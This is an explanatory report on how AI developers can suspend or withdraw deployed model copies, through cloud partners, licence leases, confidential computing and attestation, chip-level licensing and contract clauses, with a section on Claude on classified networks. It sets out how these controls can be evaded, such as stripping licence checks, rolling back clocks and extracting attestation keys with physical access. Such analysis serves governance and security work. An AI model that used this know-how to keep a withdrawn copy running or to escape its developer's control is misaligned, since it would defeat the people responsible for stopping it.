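Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic claims it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. On Bedrock, AWS runs the software that the developer delivers, so a fix like this presumably takes effect only when AWS installs it. A developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards may therefore have to either stop the model for everyone or leave the flawed version in service until each cloud provider installs the fix.

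Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed according to IBTimes UK, and it both hosts Anthropic's models and competes with them. As the operator of Bedrock, it could physically have switched Fable 5 off there as soon as its researchers became worried, but the model would have kept running on Anthropic's own service. A complaint to the government led to the model being stopped everywhere. In its notice, AWS said it removed the model at Anthropic's request and to comply with the order.

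The suspension shows that a cloud company can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the developer and the cloud company disagreed, because here both had every reason to cooperate. Anthropic was under a legal order, AWS wanted to help it comply, and Amazon had raised the original alarm. The real conflict was between Anthropic and the administration, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between them.

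### Partners with rights of their own

A cloud partner might refuse to stop a model if it had its own right to keep running the model. Partners already set their own retirement dates. AWS tells Bedrock customers that only its dates apply, even if the developer has published different ones, and Microsoft retires some OpenAI models earlier than OpenAI does and others later.

Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI planned to keep it on its own service until 23 October. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, Microsoft's date is the later one. OpenAI set their shutdown for 23 October 2026, but Microsoft lists 14 October 2027 as its customers' deadline to stop using them. A bank with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano in Microsoft's Foundry could keep using it for almost a year after OpenAI's customers had lost access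 to theirs.

These dates show that when OpenAI retires a model on its own service, the copies in Microsoft's cloud keep running until Microsoft shuts them down. They don't show whose decision would hold if the two companies disagreed, because Microsoft may have agreed all the dates with OpenAI.

AWS seems to have given OpenAI different terms for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's retirement dates apply to the model on Bedrock, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, and AWS does not guarantee a minimum period of availability. AWS still has to remove the model, but it has told customers in advance that OpenAI's timetable applies.

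Microsoft can order the emergency retirement of a model in Foundry, but Microsoft's published rules do not mention any equivalent power for the developer. Suppose OpenAI discovered that one of its models was dangerous, shut it down on its own service and asked Microsoft to do the same. Microsoft would probably agree, since it would not want to be the only company selling a model that its maker had called unsafe, and it would want access to OpenAI's next model. But if Microsoft thought the danger was exaggerated, OpenAI would have to rely on their private agreement.

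The developer's right to stop a partner from serving the model depends on the wording of their agreement. If the partner only has permission to resell the model, and the developer can end that permission by giving notice, a partner that keeps selling access after that is in breach of contract. If the partner has a licence to use the weights for a fixed number of years, the developer may have no right to end it early and could itself be in breach if it tried. A partner with a broad enough licence might also make derivatives of the model, which the developer would have to trace and argue about separately.

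A partner that builds the model into its own product is even harder to check on. If Google licensed a version of its Gemini model to a phone maker, and the phone maker ran it on its own servers behind its own voice assistant, Google would have no public catalogue entry to test. Google could withhold updates or the next version, or go to court, but it could not shut down the servers itself. The phone maker would be reluctant to shut them down because its customers' voice assistant would stop working.

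A court could order the partner to stop, and a large cloud company would probably obey, but even urgent cases take time, and the model would keep answering requests during the case. Nayara, the Indian refiner, got its Microsoft services back within days of going to court, which is quick for a court case, but AWS removed Fable 5 in an evening. A developer might also hesitate to sue a business partner. Anthropic, for example, has committed $100 billion to AWS technologies over the next decade, according to IBTimes UK, and would be suing its main supplier of computing power. A developer that wants the right to order an immediate stop would do better to negotiate it before delivering the weights.

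## Technical control of copies on a customer's own servers

When a bank runs a model on its own servers, the bank's administrators have the power that AWS used to withdraw Fable 5. The developer has only the controls it built in before delivery, such as an expiring licence or a key needed to read the weights. How well these work depends mostly on how much of the machine the customer can still inspect and change.

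### What developers sell

Until recently, companies could use the strongest models only over the internet. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first proprietary frontier model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models.

Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google says it cannot shut this version down remotely, according to *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026). The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google maintains the software.

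Google keeps much influence over the connected version. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* states that Gemini runs only on a Google-certified hardware configuration, and that Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. Google Cloud requires customers who order Gemini to provide the service tags that identify their machines. Google therefore knows which machines each copy is supposed to run on, and it could presumably stop a connected copy through the channel it uses to manage the software.

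Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, sells Gemini on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, which can be installed in the customer's building. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) quotes Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, as saying that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He said that if someone tampers with the server, it shuts down, records the violation, and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. VentureBeat cites no independent test of these claims.

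The Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI seem to give their customers much more freedom. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* promises on-premises customers full control over their data and the AI system. Customers receive a licence key to download containers, which package a model with the software to run it.

Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* recommends running its models with vLLM, a free serving program independent of Mistral. In OVHcloud's *Reference Architecture*, a guide to installing the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, the user gets the licence information from Mistral's website, downloads the weights and starts the service.

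Mistral AI's (2026) terms for use on customers' infrastructure suggest that it doesn't monitor these copies remotely. Customers whose subscription has a usage limit must count their own usage and email the figures to Mistral every quarter. They must also tell Mistral if anyone gains unauthorised access to the weights. The terms mention no technical means of switching a model off.

### Licence checks

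A licence check is code that confirms a customer has permission before letting it do something. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the check happens at download. The customer enters its licence ID to fetch a container and can then copy the container anywhere, including onto an air-gapped network. Cohere's example commands for starting a downloaded model on a single server don't include a licence ID.

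If Cohere cancelled such a licence, the customer could not download anything new, but the containers it already had would presumably keep working. Some versions may contain controls that the documentation does not show. In its agreement with customers who buy through resellers, Cohere reserves the right to build in measures that verify or prevent unauthorised use.

A developer can also put the check in the serving software, which looks for a valid licence each time it starts and closes if it finds none. This requires the developer to trust the customer's administrators, who can edit the software or load the weights into a different program. A customer that already runs a Mistral model in vLLM is not using serving software from the developer, so it has no such check to bypass.

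Even a check that is easy to remove will stop a firm that has let its subscription lapse and does not want a dispute. A firm that removes the check also does so deliberately, and may later have to explain why to an auditor.

### Leases

A lease adds an expiry date to the licence check. Suppose the serving software contacts the developer's licence server every r days, and each contact permits it to run for the next L days. To stop the copy, the developer can put the order in its reply to the next contact, which is at most r days away.

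A disconnected copy never receives the order. Its last renewal was between zero and r days ago, so it has between L − r and L days of permission left and stops by itself when they run out.

The same reasoning applies to an outage of the licence server. A customer who was about to renew when the server failed is most at risk, because that customer has only L − r days left. If the developer repairs the server within that time, everyone renews and no copy stops.

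| Lease length (L) | Renewal every (r) | Connected copy stops within | Cut-off copy stops after | Outage that stops nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | Up to 6 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 1 day | 29 to 30 days | Up to 29 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 7 days | 23 to 30 days | Up to 23 days |

The length of outage a copy can survive and the minimum delay in stopping an isolated copy both equal L − r, because in both cases the renewal fails to arrive. If a hospital's model can run for a month without contact, it will also run for a month after the developer tries to stop it while the hospital is offline. The developer cannot adjust L and r to allow longer outages without also increasing this delay.

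The third column of the table assumes that the holder stays connected and that the software obeys an explicit order to stop. If the developer only declines to renew, a connected copy still has its old permission and runs for another L − r to L days, just like an isolated one. A holder who expects an order can also disconnect the server right after a renewal and run the copy for the full L days. The developer should therefore plan on L days against an unwilling holder, and renewing more often doesn't shorten that time.

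The developer can instead reduce outages by running a second licence server in another city. Long failures should then become rare, and a shorter lease would be safe for most customers. A second server would not help a customer whose own internet line or firewall had failed, but the developer could issue that customer a longer lease over the phone after someone confirms the outage.

Google plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud run by local partners for customers with strict national requirements. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), the local operator can block updates and keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google. This will appeal to European buyers who fear a cut-off. But if Gemini on this cloud follows the same rule, a partner that disconnected could also keep serving it for up to a year against Google's wishes.

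Leases can work without a network if someone carries the renewals in by hand. If someone visited every 30 days to install a new 45-day lease, a copy would keep running for 15 to 45 days after the developer decided not to renew it. Both sides would have to accept a visitor bringing a storage device into a building that was deliberately cut off from the internet.

A lease also needs a reliable clock. The administrator of an ordinary server can set its clock back or restore the machine from a backup made while the lease was valid. The developer can make this harder by taking the time from a source the customer cannot alter, but the code that reads the time is on the customer's machine, and the customer can remove it along with the rest of the code that enforces the lease. To prevent that, the developer has to keep the customer from running the weights in any software except the developer's.

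### Encrypted weights and attestation

A developer can deliver encrypted weights and give the key only to a machine running approved software. This uses confidential computing, in which a processor protects a program and its data from the person who administers the machine.

The processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off section of the server whose memory it encrypts. As the virtual machine starts up, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software inside it. It then produces the attestation, a report that contains the fingerprint and is signed with a secret key that can be traced back to the processor's manufacturer.

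A verification service checks that the report is authentic and that the encryption key named in it belongs to that virtual machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes these checks for a service that Cohere manages itself. If the software is on the developer's approved list, the developer can send the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it. The weights are then decrypted only in protected memory.

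GPUs need similar protection. Slides from the software company Nutanix describe how Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips provide it. Only the GPU can read its own memory, its traffic with the main processor is encrypted, and it has its own attestation key from the factory.

Once the virtual machine has the key, however, it can keep running without the developer. Withholding the key takes effect only when the machine restarts and must request it again, and a well-run server may not restart for months. The developer can get around this by including a lease in the approved software. Removing the lease changes the software's fingerprint, so the machine won't receive the key the next time it requests it. Confidential computing therefore makes up for the main weakness of leases, and the earlier calculation with L and r still applies.

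Vendors mostly advertise confidential computing as a way to protect the customer's privacy. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that prompts and fine-tuning data for on-premises Gemini stay encrypted, and that unauthorised parties, including the infrastructure's operator, cannot see them. In a customer's own data centre, the operator may be the customer, and the same protection can then hide Google's weights from the customer.

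Anthropic has also studied this approach, publishing *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper covers how to design such systems and what could go wrong with them. Irregular says the aim is to secure model weights as well as the privacy of users' data. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, stealing the weights in such a design means breaking the same protections that guard users' queries. Irregular describes the work in terms of secrecy, but a developer that decides which machines may decrypt its weights can also stop approving one of them.

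Apple already uses attestation to control its software on another company's machines. In June 2026 it began extending Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware involved. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's chips should not be enough to defeat the check.

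Apple has an advantage that a model developer usually lacks, because it also makes the phones. Its devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so even if Google managed to run a version that Apple had withdrawn, iPhones would not send it requests. By contrast, if a bank kept a model running without permission, its employees would go on using it. The developer cannot block those employees, so it has to make the weights unusable.

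### What confidential computing depends on

A developer that relies on confidential computing must trust the chip makers, the service that verifies the reports and its own approved software. A bug in that software could let the customer copy the decrypted weights out of protected memory. Attestation would still succeed, because the fingerprint only identifies the program that is running and does not show whether it is safe.

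The customer's physical possession of the machine is a more serious problem. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report and receive the weights on an unprotected machine. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such attacks. The attacks matter less in a guarded cloud data centre than in a customer's own server room, where the customer decides who may open the case.

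VentureBeat's claim that even physical possession of Cirrascale's server does not give access to Gemini therefore looks too strong. The server's tamper detection may well make an attack slower and riskier, and most banks would not try one. But a determined attacker who has the server, an expert and some time is much better placed than an outsider to gain access to the model.

The fast links between GPUs can also be a weak point. According to Nutanix, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, does not protect them. A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, so parts of its computation would travel over those links in readable form. Nvidia advertises protection for these links on its newer Blackwell chips, which the connected version of Gemini uses.

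If the model on the Cirrascale server disappears whenever the power goes off, an air-gapped customer needs some way to get it back. Driggers said that loading a new version requires a private connection to Google, or a replacement server for customers who can never connect, but he did not say how the existing version reloads. If the server keeps an encrypted copy and can unlock it locally, it can restart the model without Google's consent. If it has to contact Google, a power cut at an isolated site would stop the model by accident.

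GPU confidential computing slows ordinary use only modestly. The Nutanix slides put the overhead at 0–7% when a large model is answering a steady stream of requests and 45–70% for "load-heavy workloads", and Nutanix advises customers to measure their own. The higher range might apply to a firm that keeps swapping models in and out of its GPUs, since encrypting the traffic to the GPU takes time. A bank that runs one model all day would probably notice little difference.

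Hardware support for confidential computing has been patchy but is improving. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports, from an October 2025 workshop, that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support it. By the end of November 2026, Google was offering hardware-level confidential inference on its new TPU 8tx, according to *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026). A developer that insists on confidential computing still rules out customers whose existing machines don't support it.

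### Weights that need a key to work

To rely less on secure hardware, some researchers scramble the weights so that the model produces nonsense without a key, even if the holder can read the whole file. In one type of design, an ordinary GPU does most of the calculation with scrambled weights, while a small secure component holds the key and corrects the intermediate results. This can be much faster than running the whole model inside secure hardware that has no protected GPU.

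The scrambling has to be simple, because correcting for complex scrambling would take as long as the original calculation. *Game of Arrows* (2025), a USENIX Security paper, describes an attack that exploits this simplicity by comparing the scrambled weights with those of the public model from which the private one was fine-tuned. The attack defeated every existing lightweight scheme the researchers tested, and they also propose a stronger one. The attack seems most threatening to a company that sells an improved version of an open model like Llama. If a developer trained its model from scratch and never published it, there is no related public model to compare it with.

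Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could in principle give the developer almost complete control. A customer could run encrypted weights on any machine, but the answers would also be encrypted, and the customer would need the developer's help to read each one. The developer could make the copy unusable by withholding that help, and the customer could not get around this by changing the serving software.

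Homomorphic encryption is currently far too slow for controlling model copies on a customer's servers. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, reports that the THOR system uses it to generate about 0.2 tokens (pieces of text) per second on a GPU. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes. *OpenPcc* concludes that trusted hardware is far more practical.

Cryptography can also help a developer check which model a customer is running, rather than stop the customer from running it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a customer could show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing anything else about the calculation. That might help a developer confirm that the customer had replaced a withdrawn model, at least for the answers the customer chose to prove. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that producing such proofs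 slows a model down by several orders of magnitude.

### Licences enforced by the chip

The lock could also be built into the chip. Under a proposal called offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has an up-to-date licence, which a regulator or another authority signs and the owner loads onto it. The chip needs no internet connection, since the owner can load the licence from a storage device. The chip enforces the rule on any program it runs, so the holder cannot avoid the rule by moving the weights to different serving software.

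Petrie (2024) argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* that a chip maker could add a basic version of offline licensing by updating the chip's built-in software. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the security features this would need. Petrie concedes that someone with physical access could bypass the licensing, but thinks the attack might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

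His argument is about stopping people from training powerful models, which takes thousands of chips. The Cirrascale server runs Gemini on only eight, so to keep running an unlicensed copy, a holder would have to break eight locks or buy eight older chips without them. Offline licensing might therefore be much better at preventing a secret training run than at stopping a single copy.

Letting a chip's licence expire would also stop everything else the customer runs on that hardware, possibly including another developer's model, because the licence covers the chip and not the model. The licences would come from the government or the chip maker, so a developer that wanted to stop one bank's copy would have to persuade one of them to disable the bank's GPUs.

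American politicians became interested in such controls mainly because they wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help the authorities find a smuggled chip but would not stop it from working. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted to go further by preventing chips from starting without a proper licence.

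Nvidia publicly objected to kill switches in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned it to answer questions about possible back doors in its H20 chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He accepted features like those for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them.

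Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the security argument is serious. If chips obey a remote order to shut down, anyone who steals the signing key can send that order to every hospital and power company using them. Expiring licences are somewhat safer, because a thief with the signing key could keep chips running but not switch them off. An attacker could still stop the chips by disrupting the supply of licences for more than L − r days. A chip-level lock would then stop every program on those machines, whoever made it.

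## Contract terms for suspension, revocation and remote disablement

A developer may be able to stop a copy without having the right to do so. If a bank has paid for three years of a model and the developer lets the lease lapse after one, the bank can claim its losses. If the developer has no technical way to stop the copy, it has to ask the bank to stop it or ask a court to order the bank to.

### Suspension clauses

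Developers give themselves broad rights to suspend access to the models they host. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern its API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model over the internet. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces part of the suspension clause in its *Provision record*. Anthropic may suspend a customer for breaking its policies or use restrictions, or if serving the customer becomes illegal or would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". A customer can therefore lose access without doing anything wrong.

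Anthropic may also suspend customers it can no longer serve because a supplier has cut it off. A hospital could therefore lose Claude over a dispute between Anthropic and a cloud company that the hospital has never dealt with.

Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, including lost data and lost profits. The clause on illegality looks broad enough to cover the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, so a business on these terms whose product broke as a result would probably have had to bear the loss itself. A court might refuse to apply the exclusion if Anthropic had suspended a customer in bad faith. Large customers can also negotiate their own contracts.

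In 2025 Anthropic revoked the API access of OpenAI, its main competitor, for violating its terms, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. The terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", and an Anthropic spokesman said OpenAI's staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Because Anthropic ran the service itself, it could cut off access without first proving a violation in court. To regain access, OpenAI would have had to persuade Anthropic or sue.

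In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI grants customers a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services during the Term". If OpenAI makes a change that materially reduces what the service can do, it must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on 30 days' notice. This clause does not give the customer a right to keep the old version.

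A customer that negotiates better protection should also check which document takes precedence. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict.

OpenAI also lets customers build its models into products for their own users. Those users have a contract with the product's maker, but perhaps not with OpenAI. If a user breaks OpenAI's rules, OpenAI may have to choose between cutting off the maker, which would also cut off the product's other users, and relying on the maker to deal with the offender. Developers can prepare for this with a flow-down clause, which requires the maker to impose the same rules on its users and to suspend a user when the developer asks.

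A developer can also contract directly with customers who buy its model through another company. Under its terms for Vertex, Google's AI platform, Anthropic (2024) entered into an agreement with each customer when the customer accepted the terms or first used the service. Anthropic could then enforce its rules without going through Google, although it might still have needed Google's help to end a customer's access.

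### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between several companies' models. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other Musk companies had not. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking the contract. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Musk admitted xAI had distilled OpenAI's models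 to train its own. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

These accusations would have made a weak case for ending the contract over a breach, since Cursor had committed none of the violations. But the contract also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and nobody disputed that SpaceX had bought Cursor. OpenAI could therefore act on a suspicion it might never have been able to prove. If it had waited a year to see how SpaceX behaved, it would presumably have needed another reason to cancel.

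OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest the contract provided for. By comparison, it gave all API customers six months' notice before retiring GPT-5 and o3 (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026). Cursor could keep using the models it already had during the 76 days, but OpenAI refused to supply new ones, including Astra, a forthcoming model whose hacking abilities worried OpenAI. The notice period therefore did not delay the restriction that mattered most for safety.

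After the shutoff, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that they could enter their own OpenAI API key or install OpenAI's coding extension. A personal key would work for chat but not for autocomplete or background agents. These programmers would have been OpenAI's own customers, so ending the contract with Cursor would not have affected their access. It is unclear how well the shutoff would have protected OpenAI from distillation, since its models' outputs would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

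Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reported. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Because Cursor had several suppliers, it could probably have coped with losing OpenAI.

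On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

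OpenAI has not explained in any detail why it changed its mind. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI won real protection or mainly backed down. Either way, OpenAI used its right to cancel as a bargaining tool and did not have to carry out the threat.

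### Ending a licence for weights the customer holds

OpenAI could have cut off Cursor's access to models hosted on OpenAI's machines, but a customer that has a model's weights can keep running it after the licence ends.

If the customer promised to stop using the model when the licence ended, continuing to use it is a breach of contract. It may also be copyright infringement, because running a model involves copying the weights into a computer's memory. However, it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them. Copyright more clearly protects the developer's serving software, but that doesn't help much if the customer has switched to a free program like vLLM. The developer is therefore safer with an explicit promise to stop than with copyright alone.

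The promise binds only the customer who made it. If the customer gives the weights to a subsidiary or sells the server to another firm, the new holder may never have agreed to the contract, and the developer would have to rely on copyright or trade secret law.

To enforce the promise, the developer must prove that it ended the licence for a valid reason and with the right notice, and that the customer is still running the model. Continued use may be harder to prove. If a bank uses the model only inside its own offices, for example, the developer has no outputs to examine, so the evidence might have to come from an employee.

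An audit clause can help by giving the developer, or an independent auditor, the right to inspect machines and records. Mistral uses a milder version, requiring customers to email it their usage figures every quarter. Self-reporting suits a customer that might miscount, but a customer deliberately hiding a copy will leave it out of the figures. A full inspection is better, although the auditor may still see only the servers the customer discloses.

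Courts commonly award money for a breach of contract, but a developer worried about a dangerous model needs an injunction ordering the customer to stop using it. Before granting one ahead of trial, a US court generally considers how likely the developer is to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and how the order would affect the customer and the public. An unpaid invoice is a weak reason for an early order because money would repair the harm. The developer has a much stronger case if the model helps people write malware, but that case weakens if the customer is a hospital that uses the model to read scans, because the order could disrupt patient care.

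In an emergency, a judge may issue a temporary order within days or even hours. A full trial often takes more than a year, and an appeal adds to that. If the customer is abroad, the developer may have to start again in that country's courts. A customer that ignores the order risks heavy fines, so a court order is a reasonable way to make a bank stop using its copy. It is a poor safeguard when a copy could do serious damage within days.

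After the model stops running, the developer will want the customer to delete it. Contracts often require a certificate of deletion, which is a statement signed by a senior employee. The certificate cannot prove that every copy is gone, but an executive who has to sign it has a reason to ask the IT department about backups. If the statement is false, the developer has a simple legal claim. The clause should name fine-tuned versions, because a customer could easily believe it owns a model trained on its own data.

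### Disabling a copy without a court

Lawyers call it electronic self-help when a developer disables a customer's software by technical means, such as sending a shutdown command or refusing to renew a lease, without first going to court. The copy may stop working long before a judge would have heard the case, and a customer who thinks the developer was wrong has to sue.

The developer takes a risk when it decides for itself whether a customer has breached the contract. If it disables an insurer's model over an invoice it believes is unpaid, and the insurer turns out to have paid, the developer has broken the contract. The insurer may then claim for every policy it could not sell while the model was disabled, which could come to far more than the licence fee.

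How the developer disables the copy may also matter legally. Many countries make it a crime to interfere with someone else's computer without permission. A shutdown command sent to a customer's server could fall under such a law if the customer never agreed to it. Letting a lease expire looks safer, because the customer bought permission for a limited period and the developer did nothing to the machine when it ended. That argument is weaker if the contract promised three years and the developer alone chose to enforce it with 30-day leases.

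The law on self-help differs between countries, and few precedents involve AI models. A disabling term probably has the best chance of being upheld if the customer is a business, the contract says plainly what will stop, for what reasons and after how much warning, and the developer has followed those steps exactly. Cohere's terms for customers who buy through resellers are rather vague by this standard, because they reserve the right to build in measures against unauthorised use. A customer could argue that it had agreed to a lock against piracy, not to a shutdown over a late payment.

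A hidden lock, like the one Newag denies building into its trains, is much harder to defend, because customers can't consent to something they don't know about. A court may also object if the shutdown does more than stop the model. Nayara complained that Microsoft had kept it from its own data, and a developer whose lock blocked a customer's files could face the same complaint. The developer's case would be even weaker if the shutdown endangered people, for example by stopping a model that sorts emergency calls. It would then do better to give warning and arrange a replacement, unless the model itself was the greater danger. Contracts with the US government have special rules, covered later.

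### What customers want in return

Customers have good reasons to resist these clauses. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Customers who want time to move to another model therefore have to negotiate for it.

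The simplest protection for a customer is a minimum notice period for any non-emergency stop. The customer can also ask for a limit on the length of suspensions, so that the developer must restore the service or end the contract after, say, 14 days. Otherwise the customer could have to pay for a model it can't use while the developer investigates. It may also ask the developer to suspend only the user who caused the problem, where possible.

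The developer and the customer will probably argue most about money. The customer wants compensation for a wrongful shutdown, but a developer facing a ruinous claim may hesitate to stop the model when it discovers a real danger. They could agree that the developer owes nothing for a safety stop made in good faith, even if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, but pays damages up to a fixed limit if it mistakenly stops the model over an invoice. The customer would then need a way to challenge the developer's claim that a stop was for safety, such as a right to see the evidence afterwards.

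Some customers will ask for escrow, in which a neutral company keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. This is sensible insurance for an ordinary program, but for a model it creates one more copy outside the developer's control. If the developer withdrew a dangerous model and ended support for it, the escrow company might be obliged to release the weights, so the agreement should rule out release after a safety withdrawal. If the customer already has encrypted weights, the escrow company could hold only the key.

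### A checklist for the contract

A developer has the most bargaining power before it delivers the weights, so it should settle these terms by then.

| Term | What the parties should agree |
|---|---|
| Grounds | Which events justify a stop, such as a breach, a legal order, a newly discovered danger or a change of control, and who decides that one has happened |
| Speed | Hours for a safety stop and weeks or months for a commercial one, with a named person at the holder who can act at any time |
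| Scope | Every Region, private arrangement, test copy and fine-tuned version, or a single user where that is enough |
| Technical means | The lease length and renewal interval, any shutdown command, and the customer's written consent to both |
| End of the licence | An explicit promise to stop using the weights, whether or not copyright protects them |
| Transfer | No handover of the weights to another company unless it accepts the same terms |
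| Deletion | A deadline, a signed certificate, and a date by which the holder will overwrite any remaining backups |
| Audit | Who may inspect which machines and records, how soon, and who pays |
| Flow-down | The same rules for the customer's own customers, and a duty to suspend one of them on request |
| Customer's data | Continued access to files and training data after the model stops |
| Disputes | A duty to stop first and argue afterwards in a safety case, and a court or arbitrator that can act quickly |
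| Liability | No damages for a safety stop in good faith, capped damages for a wrongful one, and a maximum length for any suspension |
| Escrow | No release of a model that the developer withdrew for safety reasons |

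## The Anthropic case and copies on classified networks

A developer whose customer holds the weights may have only the customer's promises to rely on. One of Anthropic's customers, the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's current name for itself), believed that Anthropic had much more control than that, and feared it could switch off Claude in the middle of a military operation. The dispute went to court in 2026, and the lawsuits produced an unusually detailed public account of what a developer can do to a copy of its model on a classified network.

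### How a model reaches a classified network

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In her order of 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained how these deployments work, relying on facts that neither side disputed.

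Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it delivers the model to the department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the department. The cloud provider and the department then run security tests and evaluate the model. Testers give it prompts that imitate the work it will do, and compare its answers with set baselines and with what people would answer. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback. The model can be approved for operational use only after the tests.

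Once the model is running, its weights do not change. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and it cannot see what anyone types into it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The equivalent safeguards on the commercial version can sometimes intervene during a conversation.

To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement rather than patch the old model like ordinary software, and the replacement must pass the same tests. The department therefore decides when any change takes effect. If Anthropic discovered that a deployed model gave dangerously wrong answers about a certain radar, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but the faulty model would keep running until someone on the government's side turned it off.

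OpenAI's o3 also runs on a classified network, at Los Alamos. The laboratory hosts it on its own Venado supercomputer, so OpenAI is probably in much the same position there as Anthropic is at the department. OpenAI has never had to explain in court what it can do to that copy, so the public knows less about it. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date for shutting down o3 on its own service, but if the laboratory still has o3 installed, it could keep using it for as long as its agreement with OpenAI allows.

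### The demand for "all lawful uses"

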